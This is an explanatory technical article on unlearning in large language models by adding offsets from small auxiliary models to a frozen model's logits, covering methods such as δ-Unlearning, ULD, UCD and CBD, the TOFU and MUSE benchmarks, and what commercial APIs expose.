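# Unlearning with logit offsets: using small auxiliary models to make a large, frozen language model withhold chosen training data

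## What a logit offset is and what it is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen part of its training data. For large language models, the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law and copyright. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and the New York Times's lawsuit over the use of its articles in training. Deleting documents from the training files doesn't change a model already trained on them, because their content has shaped its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Retraining the model without the documents would remove their influence, but *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) says that training one frontier model takes millions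 of GPU-hours, far too many to repeat for each request.

Most unlearning methods change the model's weights with further training. A smaller group leaves the large model frozen and adjusts its output. Two small auxiliary models run beside it, one that has learned the unwanted data and one that has not (or has learned to suppress it). At every step, the system takes the difference between their scores for each possible next word, called the logit offset, and adds it to the large model's scores.

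### The formula

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write t(v) for the logit that the large model, the target model, gives to token v, and T(v) for the resulting probability:

T(v) = exp(t(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(t(w)) over all tokens w.

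The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable.

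Suppose a target model has learned that an invented novelist was born in Baku, and it is asked for her birthplace. For simplicity, let the only possible next tokens be Baku, Paris and Rome, with logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so Baku gets 93.6% of the probability, Paris 4.7% and Rome 1.7%.

Now bring in the auxiliary models. Let b(v) be the logits of the one that has learned the novelist's biography, and a(v) those of the one that shows no trace of it. The adjusted logit of each token is

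t(v) + α · [a(v) − b(v)],

where the strength α sets how much of the offset to apply. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, and Merchant and Levy both use this formula, and differ in how they train the two small models. If the offset in the example is −4 for Baku and 0 for the two other cities, then at α = 1 the adjusted logits are 1, 2 and 1. Baku drops to 21%, Paris rises to 58% and Rome to 21%. Greedy decoding now returns Paris. A system that samples still returns Baku about one time in five.

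The same formula has a second form, which shows more plainly what the small models contribute. Softmax makes the new probability E(v) proportional to the exponential of the adjusted logit, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

E(v) ∝ exp(t(v)) · [exp(a(v)) / exp(b(v))]^α.

By the definition of softmax, exp(t(v)) equals T(v) times Z, and Z is the same for every token. The same holds for the auxiliary models, with sums of their own. All these sums are constants that disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is

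E(v) ∝ T(v) · [A(v) / B(v)]^α,

with A(v) and B(v) the probabilities that the two auxiliary models give to token v. Statisticians know this as a product of experts: a token ends up with a high probability only if the factors agree on it. The target supplies its general ability, and the small pair supplies a correction factor for each token.

Merchant and Levy describe the factor in three cases. Where the two small models agree, the ratio is near 1 and the target's probability stays roughly the same. Where A(v) is much larger than B(v), the token gains probability, and where it is much smaller, the token loses it. This is a good guide, but the ratio can be far from 1 even for a token neither small model was taught anything about. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that gives Baku less probability must give other tokens more. Suppose the informed auxiliary has logits of 4, 0 and 0 for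 Baku, Paris and Rome, and the uninformed one has 0, 0 and 0, which gives the offset in the example. The uninformed model gives Baku 33.3% and the informed one 96.5%, a ratio of 0.35. For Paris, the probabilities are 33.3% and 1.8%, a ratio of 19. The large ratio for Paris is harmless because Rome has the same ratio and only the relative sizes of the factors matter. Baku's factor is 55 times smaller than the others', a difference of about e⁴, which matches the offset of −4.

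### Where the formula came from

Before the formula was used for unlearning, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *DExperts* to keep language models from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one small model (the "anti-expert") on comments that human raters had marked as toxic and another (the "expert") on comments that no rater had marked as toxic. They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by α = 2, and added the result to the logits of GPT-2 Large. They tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. Without steering, 52% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 12% when they used the smallest expert and anti-expert.

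Two of their findings made the idea attractive for other purposes. The smallest experts steered as well as the largest, though the text was somewhat less fluent. The method also requires only the target's output scores. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and the toxic share fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. Contrastive decoding, from 2022, used the differences between models' scores to improve generated text in general. Proxy-tuning followed in 2024. Huang and colleagues, whose own work appeared at about the same time, describe it as combining the logits of small tuned models with those of a larger model to make the larger one follow instructions better.

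Unlearning borrowed this arithmetic from work on reducing toxic text, but its goal is different. A developer who wants less toxic text has little reason to worry about removing too much of it. In unlearning, the model should usually still give the chosen data some probability above zero, so an offset can suppress it too much.

### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained model is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard aim as approximating the retrained model's behaviour. Ren and colleagues write this aim as a minimisation that finds the output distribution closest to the retrained model's among those a method can reach.

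In the example, suppose the retrained model's logits for Baku, Paris and Rome are −1, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 3.5%, 70.5% and 25.9%. Its training data contained nothing about the novelist, but Baku still gets some probability because it is a city and people are born there. The offset that would turn the target into this model is −6, 0, 0. The small models supplied −4, 0, 0, so at α = 1 the adjusted system gives Baku six times the probability that it should have. The offset's transfer is how closely the small models' offset matches the change that retraining would make in the target, and the whole approach depends on it. If the ratio A(v)/B(v) were the same as the ratio between the retrained model's probability and the target's, multiplying the target's probabilities by it would return the retrained model exactly.

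An offset can also over-unlearn, which means pushing the probability of the forgotten content below what the retrained model would give it, here below 3.5%. That is fine for some uses, and Merchant and Levy give suppressing toxic content as an example. Their counterexample is an analyst who wants to know how a model would have traded before the crash of 2008, and so needs it to forget the crash. If people at the time would have put the chance of a recession at 20%, an over-unlearned model gives a lower figure, and its simulated trades are wrong because it underestimates the risk instead of overestimating it. Over-unlearning can also harm privacy, since a suspiciously improbable answer can reveal what someone asked to have removed.

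This standard is hard to apply to a commercial model because nobody has the retrained version to compare with. Qiu and colleagues say that complete retraining is generally infeasible at this scale and that outside auditors cannot access the training data. They therefore use a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. A system that never says Baku meets this goal but not the stricter standard. The stricter standard is appropriate when the purpose is to imitate a model trained without the data, as in the finance case, but the looser goal may be enough for a publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel.

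Meeting the standard does not mean that the data has gone. Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge from the weights and those that suppress it in the output, and they put logit-difference methods in the second group. The frozen target still gives Baku a probability of 94%, and anyone who can run it without the auxiliary models will get that answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression at the output. They also report growing doubt about whether the methods that alter weights achieve removal either, so the distinction between the two groups is less clear in practice than in intention.

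### TOFU: invented authors

Testing this requires a case in which the retrained model exists. TOFU and MUSE, the two benchmarks that most of this literature relies on, create one in the same way. They take a published model and fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together, which gives the target model, and another on the retain set only, which gives the retrained model. This takes little compute but is less realistic, because the forget set is introduced only in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, to a model that was not previously trained on it.

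For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). The test questions cover the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, to show how far damage spreads beyond the forgotten material. The benchmark scores answers with three measures.

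ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that reappear, in the same order, in the model's greedy answer. It rewards shared phrasing as much as shared facts. For example, one reference answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would be wrong but still score 0.8. This helps explain why a retrained model scores well above zero on authors it was not trained on.

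Answer probability is the probability a model gives to the whole reference answer, adjusted for length so that long answers do not look worse than short ones. It can reveal knowledge that ROUGE misses. Huang and colleagues tuned every method in their comparison until its ROUGE on the forget set roughly matched the retrained model's 38.9%. A large model they fine-tuned to answer "I don't have that information" reached 38.1% but still gave the true answers a probability of 92.5%, against 15.2% in the retrained model.

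The truth ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer. It uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A model with the knowledge has a low ratio, so higher is better on the forget set. If the three cities in the Baku example stand in for complete answers, the truth ratio is 0.03 for the target, 1.9 for the adjusted system and 13.7 for the retrained model. On the three other sets, Maini and colleagues report 1 minus the ratio, with a floor at zero, so that higher is better there too. Readers have to check which version a paper uses, because *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for these tests, redefines the truth ratio so that a high value means more knowledge.

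From these measures Maini and colleagues build two summary figures. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, the three measures on each of the three sets that the model should retain. A harmonic mean falls towards zero if any of its parts does, so good answers on general facts cannot offset gibberish about real authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here the distributions are the truth ratios of all questions in the forget set, for the unlearned model and for the retrained one. A value near 1 means that the test detected no difference between the two models, and a value below 0.05 means by the usual convention that it did. Maini and colleagues got 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a model trained on all the authors with one that never saw the forgotten tenth.

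None of the simple weight-changing methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B got a forget quality (a p-value) above 0.01 on the smallest forget set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 on that set for ULD, a method it introduced that subtracts the logits of a model trained to remember the forget set. The difference is large, but the set has only 40 questions, and a test on 40 questions misses discrepancies that a test on 400 would find, so p-values from different splits are not comparable. The test also pools all questions, so a model that remembers one author and over-forgets another can in principle pass. Forget quality must also be read alongside model utility, because on the larger forget sets the models in Maini and colleagues' study that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

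### MUSE: news and novels

TOFU is small, at about 150,000 tokens, and consists of questions and answers. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses running text. Its News collection contains BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random, with 0.8 million tokens to forget. Its Books collection has the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles about them from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set, so the model has the awkward task of forgetting the books while keeping what fans wrote about them.

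A copyright holder would ask for the verbatim memorization test, which gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and uses ROUGE to compare its continuation with the real one. Knowledge memorization instead scores the model's answers to questions about the forget set's content. Utility is the same question-answering score on the retain set, where it should stay high.

The third measure, PrivLeak, asks whether an outsider could detect that the forget set had ever been in the training data. It relies on a membership inference attack, which exploits the fact that text from the training data tends to look unusually probable to the model. The attack tries to separate the forget set from a holdout set, similar articles that the model never saw, and its success has a standard summary, the AUC. A value of 0.5 means guessing. In the convention of Lee and colleagues a value near 0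 means that the forget set looks far too familiar, and a value near 1 that it looks far too strange. PrivLeak compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

The ideal score is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5% and +5%. Negative scores mean under-unlearning and positive scores mean over-unlearning. On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so scores can range from −100% to about +113%.

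Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set by running ordinary training backwards. Its results show why these metrics should be read together. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it cut verbatim memorization on News to 4.9, far below the retrained model's 20.8, but PrivLeak was 108% because the passages had become so improbable that an observer could tell they had been removed. Gradient ascent alone had a PrivLeak of 5.2%, almost a pass, but only because it had destroyed the model, which scored zero on every question about the retain set.

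The values for the two reference models illustrate each scale. The TOFU values come from Huang and colleagues, who removed 10 authors; the MUSE News values come from Lee and colleagues; and the aggregate in the last row comes from Dorna and colleagues.

| Measure | Before unlearning | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ROUGE on forget set (%) | 95.6 | 38.9 |
| TOFU, answer probability on forget set (%) | 98.3 | 15.2 |
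| TOFU, truth ratio on forget set (scaled, %) | 49.5 | 65.6 |
| MUSE News, verbatim memorization | 58.4 | 20.8 |
| MUSE News, knowledge memorization, forget set | 63.9 | 33.1 |
| MUSE News, knowledge score, retain set | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| MUSE News, PrivLeak (%) | −99.8 | 0 |
| OpenUnlearning aggregate on TOFU | 0.00 | 0.58 |

### The OpenUnlearning aggregate

Dorna and colleagues combine many measures into a single figure on TOFU, the harmonic mean of three scores between 0 and 1. The memorization score combines four measures of remaining knowledge and, despite its name, goes up as the model forgets. The privacy score combines four membership inference attacks. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check that answers to forgotten questions are still fluent.

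The retrained model has an aggregate score of only 0.58. Its privacy and utility scores are almost perfect, at 1.00 and 0.99, but its memorization score is 0.31 because it can still guess some answers and reproduce the phrasing of others. Retraining is the ideal outcome, yet other methods can score higher by forgetting more than it does. For example, a method with 0.60 for memorization and 0.90 for both of the others would reach about 0.77. The privacy score partly counteracts this. GradDiff, the gradient-ascent method with training on the retain set, scored 0.97 for memorization but 0.003 for privacy, so its aggregate was 0.009. For a user who wants a faithful copy of the retrained model, the distance to each of its three scores is more informative than the aggregate.

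Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained 30 models with the forget set's knowledge and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95. Extraction strength, which records how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word, scored 0.92, and plain ROUGE scored 0.79. The ranking may not hold everywhere, since it comes from one model with a billion parameters and one benchmark, but it is reason enough to distrust a claim of forgetting based on ROUGE alone.

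The privacy measures need a holdout set that closely matches the forget set, and usually the retrained model as well. Someone handling a real deletion request has neither, so Dorna and colleagues tuned each method's settings only on memorization and utility, and looked at privacy afterwards.

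## Checking what access the model's provider gives

The formula t(v) + α · [a(v) − b(v)] requires the target's score for every token in its vocabulary, recalculated each time a token is added to the text. Anyone with the model's files can read these scores directly. Most people can reach a commercial model only through an API, an interface that accepts text over the internet and returns a reply, so the provider decides how much of the calculation they see. It makes sense to check this before training any small models, because limited access rules out some methods.

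### Four levels of access

A person with the target model's weights can run the model, read its logits, retrain it or reuse parts of it. One level down, the provider keeps the weights but returns the full logits, one number per token in the vocabulary, for any text the customer sends. Below that, the customer gets partial probabilities, usually the log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens ("top-k"), sometimes with a logit-bias parameter that lets the customer add numbers to the logits of chosen tokens without seeing those logits. At the lowest level, the API returns only text.

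Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Huang and colleagues use it for any model whose weights are unavailable, even if it returns full logits. In *CBD*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) call access to full logits without weights "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for text-only access. So a method described as working on black-box models may not work with an API that returns only text.

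δ-Unlearning, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs the target's logits twice. It trains one of its two small models through the combined output, so the training loss depends on what the target predicts for the training text. Since the target never changes, a single pass over that text in advance supplies all the logits. They must cover the whole vocabulary at every position, though, and the answers in question are ones that the trainer supplies and the target did not write. In use, the system needs the target's logits again at every step.

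Two other methods do not use the target model until inference. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD* (Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding), fine-tune one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and Merchant and Levy do much the same in Divergence Decoding. But UCD requires a small model whose earlier training did not include the forget set. Such a model was easy to find for MUSE's news articles, because they are newer than Llama 2's training data. For the Harry Potter books, Suriyakumar and colleagues would have had to train a model from scratch, so they left that test out.

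ULD is less suited to an API than its simple subtraction of logits makes it seem, because building its small model requires the target's weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* builds the small model from the target's first layers (for example, 8 of Llama 2's 32) and its output head, which turns internal values into logits, and adds only small trainable matrices to the copied layers. The subtraction itself requires only that the two models share a vocabulary, so an independent small model with the same tokens could in principle work, but that would be a different design from the published one. Xie and colleagues class ULD as gray-box, which is accurate for using the method but not for building the small model.

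| Method | Needed from the target in training | Needed from the target in use |
|---|---|---|
| δ-Unlearning | Full logits on the training text, computed once | Full logits at every step |
| ULD | Weights of the first layers and output head | Full logits at every step |
| UCD | Nothing | Log-probabilities of the full vocabulary at every step |
| Divergence Decoding | Nothing | Full logits at every step |
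| Divergence Decoding, distilled into the target | Weights | Nothing further: the altered model runs alone |
| CBD | Nothing | Text |

### What providers offer in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat interface, listed two relevant features. A customer can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of the reply, and these work as well as logits in the formula. The customer can also send a logit bias, which gives each listed token a number between −100 and 100 that the server adds to the token's logit before it draws the next token. A value of −100 effectively bans a token.

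This is far fewer values than full logits, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The log-probabilities also cover only text the model writes, not text the customer supplies. The training stage of δ-Unlearning therefore can't be run, because it needs the target's scores on the reference answers in the forget set. Smallest.ai, a minor provider, offers a logit bias and the same maximum of 20 tokens, according to its *Supported Parameters*, and rejects requests for the log-probabilities of supplied text because they would make the response too large. Weights & Biases also lists log-probabilities and a logit bias for its hosted chat endpoint. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold full logits, which would make it easier to copy a model by distillation.

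Reasoning models add another obstacle because they generate hidden reasoning before the reply, and OpenAI returns log-probabilities only for the visible message. The auxiliary models need the same preceding text as the target for their offset to fit. If the hidden reasoning already contains "born in Baku", the target assigns Baku a higher probability than it would from the question alone, so an offset that the small models compute from the question alone will be too weak.

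OpenAI lets customers switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Log-probabilities may still be unavailable with reasoning off, because OpenAI warns that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Merchant and Levy needed log-probabilities to score generated images, but GPT-5-nano did not provide them. They used the older GPT-4o mini instead, which OpenAI still listed in October 2026 without a shutdown date.

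A customer of Google, Anthropic or any other provider should check the same points for the exact model they intend to use: how many log-probabilities it returns, whether it scores supplied text, whether it accepts a logit bias, and whether it can continue an unfinished answer. If the model is open-weight, the customer can avoid these limits by downloading it and running it on their own or rented hardware, which gives them the weights and every logit.

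### Reweighting the tokens that come back

With top-k log-probabilities, a customer can apply the offset on their own computer. They send the prompt and the answer so far, and ask for one more token along with its 20 most likely alternatives. They run the two auxiliary models on the same text, add α times the difference to each returned log-probability, and convert the results to probabilities that add up to 1. Then they draw a token from this list, append it to the answer and send the next request.

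The system cannot output tokens outside the list that the API returns. In the example of the novelist's birthplace, the offset gave 21% for Baku, 58% for Paris and 21% for Rome. If the API returned only the top two tokens, the customer would get 27% for Baku, 73% for Paris and nothing for Rome, although the retrained model gives Rome 26%. A list of 20 tokens is less likely to omit a good answer, but on a passage that the target has memorized, the other 19 tokens may all be poor continuations.

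The loss matters most when the offset is supposed to raise a token that the target would hardly ever choose. An offset can do this when full logits are available. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on maths problems whose solutions put four hash signs before the final answer. They then added the difference between this model's logits and the untuned version's to the logits of larger Llama 2 models that had not had this training. More than 99.7% of the larger models' solutions followed the format. An unlearning system that should reply "I don't have that information" relies on the same effect, and it fails if the first word of the refusal isn't among the 20 tokens returned.

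### Sending the offset as a logit bias

A logit bias avoids this problem because the server adds it to the full set of logits. A token in 5,000th place can still come first if its bias is large enough. To generate each token, the customer runs the auxiliary models on the text so far, sends α times the offset as the bias and requests a single token. If the biases cover the whole vocabulary, the server samples from exactly the distribution the formula gives, even though the customer never sees the large model's logits.

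However, the bias stays fixed for the whole request, while the offset changes with every token. The customer therefore has to make one request per token, as with reweighting, and this is slow and expensive. Sending one bias for a whole answer would turn the offset into a crude word filter. For example, a penalty on "Baku" would also apply when someone asks for the capital of Azerbaijan.

OpenAI states no maximum length for the list of biases, but sending tens of thousands of entries with every token would be unwieldy, so a customer will probably send only the entries that matter. Tokens left off the list get a bias of 0, so the biases sent must be measured relative to the offsets of the omitted tokens. In the example, the auxiliary models' log-probabilities differ by −1.06 for Baku and by +2.94 for both Paris and Rome. Sending only the −1.06 for Baku leaves its probability at 84%, whereas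 the full offset would lower it to 21%. The correct single entry is −1.06 − 2.94 = −4. Since only differences between logits matter, the customer can first shift every entry in the offset by the same amount, so that most are near 0, and then send only those that are not.

Merchant and Levy also have a variant that blocks a fixed number of tokens at each step instead of adding a graded offset. This would work well with the parameter, since it needs only a short list of tokens set to −100, provided that the two small models alone rank the tokens to block.

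### One token from GPT-3.5

Both routes need an API that can continue an answer from where it stopped. OpenAI's older interface for GPT-3 continued any text, which let the 2021 toxicity experiment steer whole passages using 100 log-probabilities per step. Two or three years later, Liu and colleagues could adjust only a single token with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The API returned only the top five log-probabilities, and it treated every request as a new turn in the conversation, so they could not give it a partial answer to complete. OpenAI's current reference also lists no parameter for continuing an unfinished message. A customer can ask for a continuation in the prompt, but the model may start again or change the wording, and its probabilities then differ from those it would have had in the middle of its own answer.

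Liu and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the tokens for the letters A to D matter. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and they wanted to update it to answer 3,531 questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They made the informed small model by training Llama-2-7B on ten web articles retrieved for each question, and paired it with the original Llama-2-7B. They adjusted GPT-3.5's probabilities for the four letters and took the most probable letter as the answer. They dropped the 1.8% of questions for which none of the letters was among GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

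GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain, but the small model itself gained far more from the articles, rising from 28.4% to 37.2%. The set-up was also favourable, because Liu and colleagues had chosen the articles to match the test questions. The experiment shows that a pair of weak models can shift a closed commercial model in the intended direction, but only for a single token and by adding knowledge instead of removing it. The same set-up could not produce TOFU's answers, which are full sentences. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the same version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in September 2024.

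### CBD: choosing which model answers

When the API returns only text, there are no scores to adjust. Xie and colleagues designed CBD (Controlled Behavioral Divergence) for this situation. It uses a pair of small models much like the pair used to compute an offset, but only to decide whether a prompt should reach the target model.

Both small models start from TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, which had not been trained on the forget set. One is left unchanged as the reference model. The other, the probe model, is trained on the answers in the forget set, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the reference model's. The two models' predictions should then differ on prompts about the forgotten material and match on all others.

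The system measures the disagreement at each position t. If R and P are the next-token distributions of the reference and the probe, it computes

d(t) = ½ · [KL(R ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ R)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Its value depends on their order, so the formula averages both directions. The relevance score of a prompt is the average of d(t) over several positions. For open questions, these positions lie along a fixed answer text that both models score. For multiple-choice questions, they are the positions near the answer letter. If the score is above a threshold, the reference model answers the prompt. Otherwise, the target answers as usual. Xie and colleagues set the threshold using validation prompts from both sets.

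Prompts about forgotten and retained material can be almost identical, which makes them hard to separate. For example, TOFU has the same question about Adib Jarrah and Femi Oluwatoyin: whether anyone has adapted their works for the screen. In one of the test splits, the model should forget Jarrah and remember Oluwatoyin. Training the probe on the question about Jarrah also changes its predictions on the one about Oluwatoyin, because most of the wording is the same.

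To separate the two, Xie and colleagues restrict training to those changes in the probe's weights that affect the forget set much more than the retain set. For a small change Δw, the shift in the probe's predictions, measured by KL, is approximately ½ · Δwᵀ F Δw. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each combination of weights. They estimate one matrix, F_f, from the gradients on forget-set examples and another, F_r, from those on retain-set examples. They then look for directions that make Δwᵀ F_f Δw as large as possible while Δwᵀ (F_r + μI) Δw stays within a fixed budget. The added term μI, a small number times the identity matrix, prevents the method from treating a direction as free of cost merely because the sample contained too few examples to show any. The solutions satisfy

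F_f v = λ · (F_r + μI) v,

which mathematicians call a generalized eigenvalue problem. Each solution v is a direction in which the weights can move, and λ is the amount of change it causes on the forget set per unit of cost on the retain set.

Suppose there are only two directions. One reflects the shared wording of the questions and has a sensitivity of 4 on both sets. The other reflects the author's name and has a sensitivity of 3 on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set. With μ = 0.1, λ is 4/4.1, or about 1, for the wording and 3/0.3, or 10, for the name. The method picks the name direction, even though changing the wording direction would affect the forget set more. In practice, Xie and colleagues keep several directions with the highest λ and project the forget-set part of every training step onto them. The full matrices would be too large to handle, so they get the same directions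 by solving a much smaller problem with one row for each forget-set example.

This step is essential. Xie and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that only blocks directions in which the retain set is active. On TOFU's smallest forget set, both rules separated the prompts well, with an AUC of 0.99 for the Fisher method and 0.96 for the simpler rule. On the largest forget set, the Fisher method scored 0.96, but the simpler rule fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, CBD diverted 93% of the questions about forgotten authors and 3% of the questions it should have let through.

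The main results come from two datasets. One is that largest TOFU set, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target. The other is WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with Zephyr-7B as the target. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measures the damage to the model's other knowledge. "Offset" is Xie and colleagues' version of δ-Unlearning. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

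| | TOFU forget set: ROUGE | TOFU forget set: answer probability | TOFU: model utility | WMDP: accuracy | MMLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target before unlearning | 91.9 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| Retrained model | 39.9 | 32.8 | 73.1 | – | – |
| ULD | 18.7 | 75.9 | 62.5 | 49.4 | 59.0 |
| Offset | 27.0 | 75.3 | 35.2 | 50.6 | 58.2 |
| CBD | 38.2 | 28.7 | 74.9 | 25.7 | 52.7 |

CBD comes close to the retrained model on TOFU, and its WMDP accuracy is about the same as random guessing among four options. But these scores mostly reflect TinyLlama, which writes nearly all the answers to forgotten questions. TinyLlama was never trained on the TOFU authors and apparently contains little information about the hazardous subjects. The 7% of forgotten questions that the system fails to divert get the target's memorised answer in full. On MMLU, the loss of 6.3 points comes from harmless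 questions that the system diverts by mistake. If accuracy on a diverted question falls from 59% to about 25%, the system would be diverting nearly one MMLU question in five, which is a serious drawback for a general-purpose assistant.

The poor results of the two logit methods are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues lowered the answer probability on the forget set to 15.2% with δ-Unlearning, the same as their retrained model, whereas the Offset system in the table barely lowered it. Differences in tuning may explain part of this gap. The formulas also differ, because Huang and colleagues add the updated small model's logits and subtract the frozen one's, while Xie and colleagues print the signs reversed. If Xie and colleagues' code follows the printed formula and trains the small model to forget, the offset pushes the large model's logits in the wrong direction.

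CBD also differs from an offset in that it assigns the whole answer to one model. An offset changes the target's probabilities a little or a lot at each token, so the target can write most of an answer as usual and lose only the forgotten detail. With CBD, someone who asks for a long essay on modern novelists, with one paragraph on a forgotten author, gets either an essay by a model with 1.1 billion parameters or one by the unaltered target. CBD also makes its decision before the target has written anything, so it can miss forgotten material that only comes up in the target's answer. As a way of approximating what a retrained model would say, it is closer to a filter with a substitute model than to unlearning. It may be good enough for an application that only has to keep a known set of topics away from the target, and it is the only method in the first table that works with text alone.

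### Who applies the offset

Huang and colleagues present δ-Unlearning as a method for models whose weights are unavailable, and Merchant and Levy suggest their method as a guardrail for "API locked models". In practice, though, usually only the company that owns a commercial model can read its full logits. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large model directly for comparison, which they could do only because they had its weights.

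A customer who manages to apply an offset changes only their own service. Suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot on a rented model and adds an offset so that it doesn't recite a rival's articles. The newspaper's readers see the adjusted output, but every other customer of the same API still gets the original model. If the rival sues the provider, or a private person asks the provider to delete their data, the newspaper's offset doesn't help. For personal data, it could make things worse. Divergence Decoding, UCD and CBD all need a small model that has learned the forget set to run alongside the target, so the customer would be creating another model that has memorised the data. δ-Unlearning avoids this, since neither of its small models has to learn the data.

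A customer's offset makes more sense when only the customer needs the model to forget. The analyst who wants to simulate trading before the 2008 crash is a good example. What other users can get out of the model doesn't affect the simulation, and the analyst has no reason to get around the offset.

The provider can apply an offset for every customer at once, but it could also change the weights, so the case for an offset depends on convenience and lower computing needs. Xie and colleagues point out that a company that edits a deployed model has to validate, approve and release it again, which delays requested deletions. Huang and colleagues argue that δ-Unlearning lets the provider keep one large model and a collection of small ones, and combine them differently for different customers or requests. Training also takes less hardware. Suriyakumar and colleagues ran UCD for Llama-2-70B on four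 H200 graphics processors, and report that the weight-changing methods they compared it with were not feasible on eight.

These advantages hold only if every request passes through the small models. Xie and colleagues state this assumption for CBD, and it also applies to an offset that a provider runs on its own servers. A provider can enforce it for customers of a closed model, but a company that publishes its weights cannot, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the small ones. For that company, an offset is useful only as a step towards changing the weights, for instance by distilling the adjusted output into the target model.

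## Training a small model to forget through the combined output

δ-Unlearning suits a provider that can read its model's full logits but wants to leave the weights alone. Huang and colleagues train one small model to suppress the forget set, and they calculate the training loss on the output of the whole system, with the offset already added.

### The procedure

1. Take a small model whose weights are available and make two copies of it. It has to share the target's tokenizer, as Ren and colleagues point out, because the formula adds the scores token by token.
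2. Freeze the target and one of the copies.
3. For each training text, compute the combined logits t(v) + α · [a(v) − b(v)], where a(v) comes from the trainable copy and b(v) from the frozen one.
4. Compute an unlearning loss on the resulting probabilities E(v), and use it to update the trainable copy.
5. Stop when the system has forgotten enough. Keep both copies, since the offset requires both.

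The two copies start out identical, so the offset is zero for every text and the system behaves exactly like the target.

The example of the invented novelist shows why the loss should be computed from the combined output. The target gives Baku 93.6%, while an uninformed small model gives Baku, Paris and Rome equal probability. Suppose a developer trains the small model on its own until it gives Baku 3.5%, the retrained model's figure. This lowers its logit for Baku by only 2.6, and with that offset the combined system would still give Baku 52%. The correct offset is −6, and the developer can only tell from the combined output that the target needs such a large change.

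Training uses three models, but two of them are frozen, so one pass before training supplies all their logits, as Huang and colleagues note in their 2024 preprint. At each position in the text, the trainer can merge the two models' logits for each vocabulary token v into one stored number, t(v) − α · b(v). The text about ten TOFU authors is roughly 7,500 tokens long. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 and two bytes per number, the stored logits take up about half a gigabyte.

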